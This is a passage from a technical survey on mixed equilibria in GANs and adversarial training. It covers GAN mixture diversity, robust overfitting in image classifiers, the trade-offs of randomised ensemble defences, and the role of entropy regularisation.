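Arora and colleagues trained up to five generators against as many discriminators and learned a weight for each network. Some weights tended to shrink towards zero, so they added an entropy term to keep the weights more even. This term uses the entropy of the weights over a few networks, rather than the entropy of a distribution over network parameters, as in Langevin dynamics. On CIFAR-10, they measured the inception score, which rewards images that a classifier labels confidently and that cover many classes. Five standard convolutional GANs scored 7.72, compared with 7.16 for one and 7.34 for a single GAN five times as large, so the gain didn't come only from extra parameters. The five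 GANs still scored below the best single GAN of another design, at 8.59, and real images, at 11.24.

A later test found no gain in diversity from such a mixture. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) used the birthday paradox, which implies that if a generator produces $N$ images with equal probability, a sample of about $\sqrt N$ probably contains a duplicate. A program picked out the most similar pairs of generated faces, and the researchers checked these by eye for near-duplicates. For both a single GAN and a mixture of three, a sample of 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests at most about 160,000 distinct faces, compared with more than 200,000 in the training set. Estimated diversity grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, much as the theory suggests.

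Training the networks separately may work better. In *AdaGAN* (2017), an equal mixture of independently trained generators covered clearly more of the data than a single generator. Those generators don't play a joint game, so this result is evidence for ensembles rather than mixed equilibria.

### Diversity in newer generators

In the R3GAN experiments by Huang and colleagues, stable training was not enough to make the generator cover all the data. The experiments used images of stacked digits with 1,000 possible combinations. With both gradient penalties, training was stable under either loss, but the generator produced only 693 combinations under the original GAN loss. Changing the payoff to the relativistic loss raised this to all 1,000.

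Recall is roughly the share of real images that have similar generated ones. On small ImageNet images, R3GAN reached a recall of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for an older GAN and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. These scores may be too high, since *CADMA* (2026) finds that measures of this kind can systematically overestimate coverage.

*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) found that diffusion models, like GANs, generate images that are consistently less diverse than real test images. It measured diversity with the Vendi score, an entropy-based estimate of the effective number of different images in a sample. A GAN trained on 100,000 ImageNet images was also much less diverse than one trained on a million, so some of the shortfall probably comes from limited data, which a better algorithm for the same game wouldn't fix. *Visualizing Distribution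 Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the training objective can also affect whether fast generators distilled from slower ones lose coverage.

### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, getting closer to a solution of the training game can make the model worse. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that after a certain point, the error under attack keeps falling on the training images but rises on test images, which is called robust overfitting. The table gives test errors under attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

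| Dataset | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping training early was the best simple remedy. With it, plain adversarial training performed as well as TRADES, a newer method that had appeared to be a large improvement. Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't remove the problem.

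Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute it to how the network treats features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help the network tell a car from a frog, but they also raise its score for "truck". Late in training, the network can reduce its training loss further only by relying less on such features, which makes it less robust on new images. This would explain why soft labels, which give some probability to similar classes, reduce the problem.

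Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that adversarial training uses the wrong payoff. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, but users care about classification errors. Suppose there are ten classes. One attack leaves 11% on the correct class and at most 10% on any other, for a loss of 2.2. Another leaves 49% on the correct class and 51% on a wrong one, for a loss of 0.71. An attacker who maximises the loss chooses the first attack, even though only the second makes the classifier answer incorrectly.

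They instead have the attacker maximise the gap between a wrong class's score and the correct one's, while the classifier still minimises cross-entropy. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, robust overfitting disappeared and robustness was comparable to standard methods. But the game is no longer zero-sum, so the min-max convergence theorems don't apply to it.

The mismatch is unlikely to be the only cause of robust overfitting, because more data can also remove the overfitting. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept a standard loss and added up to 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. Robust overfitting disappeared in their tests, and their best CIFAR-10 classifier was 70.7% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

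Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this arguably the most effective remedy so far. They reached 72.0% by also training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features. The problem remains where such data are unavailable or require too many resources to use, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes it as a central failure mode. The most robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the ten most robust models on each benchmark it covers score 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points below the median ordinary model.

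A network can have almost no training error under attack and still be robust on new data. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that, under conditions on the data and the attack, this is true of infinitely many large networks. Networks that generalise badly can fit the training data equally well, so the training payoff can't be used to tell the two kinds apart.

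### What would one deploy?

The natural way to use a mixed equilibrium in a GAN is to draw a generator at random for each image, which matches how the payoff is defined. This takes no more computation per image than a single generator, but it requires storing all the generators. At four bytes per parameter, a hundred networks of 100 million parameters each together take up 40 gigabytes.

To classify an input, one can draw a network at random or average the networks' output probabilities. Averaging a hundred networks takes a hundred times as much computation as running one, but it preserves the equilibrium's guarantee on the cross-entropy loss. Because $-\log$ is convex, the loss of the averaged probabilities against any given attack is at most the average of the networks' losses.

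No such guarantee holds for the error rate. Dbouk and Shanbhag construct an example in which the averaged classifier has a higher error rate under attack than any of its members. Drawing a member at random instead gives an error rate no higher than the worst member's.

Nothing in the theory justifies averaging the parameters. For a classifier that predicts the sign of $v\tanh(ws)$, the networks with $w=v=1$ and $w=v=-1$ compute the same function, but averaging their parameters gives $w=v=0$, a network that outputs zero for every input. Changing the signs of both $w$ and $v$ never changes the payoff, so on a symmetric parameter domain the unique regularised equilibrium gives $(w,v)$ and $(-w,-v)$ equal probability. Its average parameters are therefore zero, whatever the task and the temperature.

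Averaging weights along a single training run can work because successive versions of one network usually stay close together. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied training against a fast one-step attack, where robustness to stronger attacks can suddenly collapse. The running average of the weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. This result doesn't extend to averaging a population whose members have settled in different low-loss regions.

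Randomising also weakens the worst-case guarantee, which now covers only the average over the random draw, and only if the attacker can't see which network is drawn. If every query draws a new network and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who can try 20 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping a single drawn network prevents repeated draws, but it lets the attacker study that network, whose error may be well above the average. Randomised defences are also harder to evaluate. Huang, Chen and Lin note that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that rely on randomness at inference because attacks adapted to them frequently succeed.

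A majority vote over draws fixed in advance avoids this randomness, and *Distributional Adversarial Loss* shows that the number of draws needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. This logarithm can still be large, about 8,700 if the attacker can change each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels in either direction.

### Is entropy useful in itself?

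Entropy, used so far mainly to make the dynamics converge, might also be desirable in itself. Networks that fit equally well get the same training payoff, so spreading probability over many of them seems safer than relying on one. Entropy also favours wide valleys. If two valleys are equally deep but one curves four times as sharply in each of ten directions, the wider one receives about 1,000 times as much probability at low temperature. Many researchers expect solutions in wide valleys to generalise better, because small changes to the weights hardly affect them.

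Also, the learner's Gibbs distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior for a uniform prior over the parameters when the attack is fixed, the loss is cross-entropy averaged over $n$ examples, and the temperature is $1/n$. Averaging the models' output probabilities over this distribution then gives the standard Bayesian prediction.

The uniform prior is a problem because it depends on how the designer parameterizes the network. Suppose a network computes $v\max(ws,0)$, with $v$ and $w$ between 0 and 1. For positive inputs, only the slope $vw$ matters. If $v$ and $w$ are uniform, the slope is below 0.1 with probability 33%. If the designer instead makes the slope a single uniform parameter, that probability is 10%. "As spread out as possible" therefore means different things for the same task and the same set of functions. The width of a valley has the same problem, because doubling $w$ and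 halving $v$ leaves the function unchanged but changes the curvature in each weight.

A wide spread over parameters also does not ensure varied behaviour. Rearranging a generator's hidden units changes its parameters but not its images, so a population spread over all the rearrangements still produces only that generator's images. In the linear-quadratic GAN, the entropy term was even harmful, because it selected a population whose output did not match the shape of the data.

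Farnia and colleagues propose rewarding the entropy of the generated images instead, measured through their similarity. When they guided a diffusion model with this reward, its images became more diverse and closer to the real data on standard measures. Image diversity has a clearer meaning for the task, though it depends on how one measures similarity. One could also replace the entropy reward with a KL penalty relative to a chosen reference distribution over networks. Reparametrizing the networks then makes no difference, provided one transforms the reference distribution to match, but someone still has to choose a reference that favours good networks.
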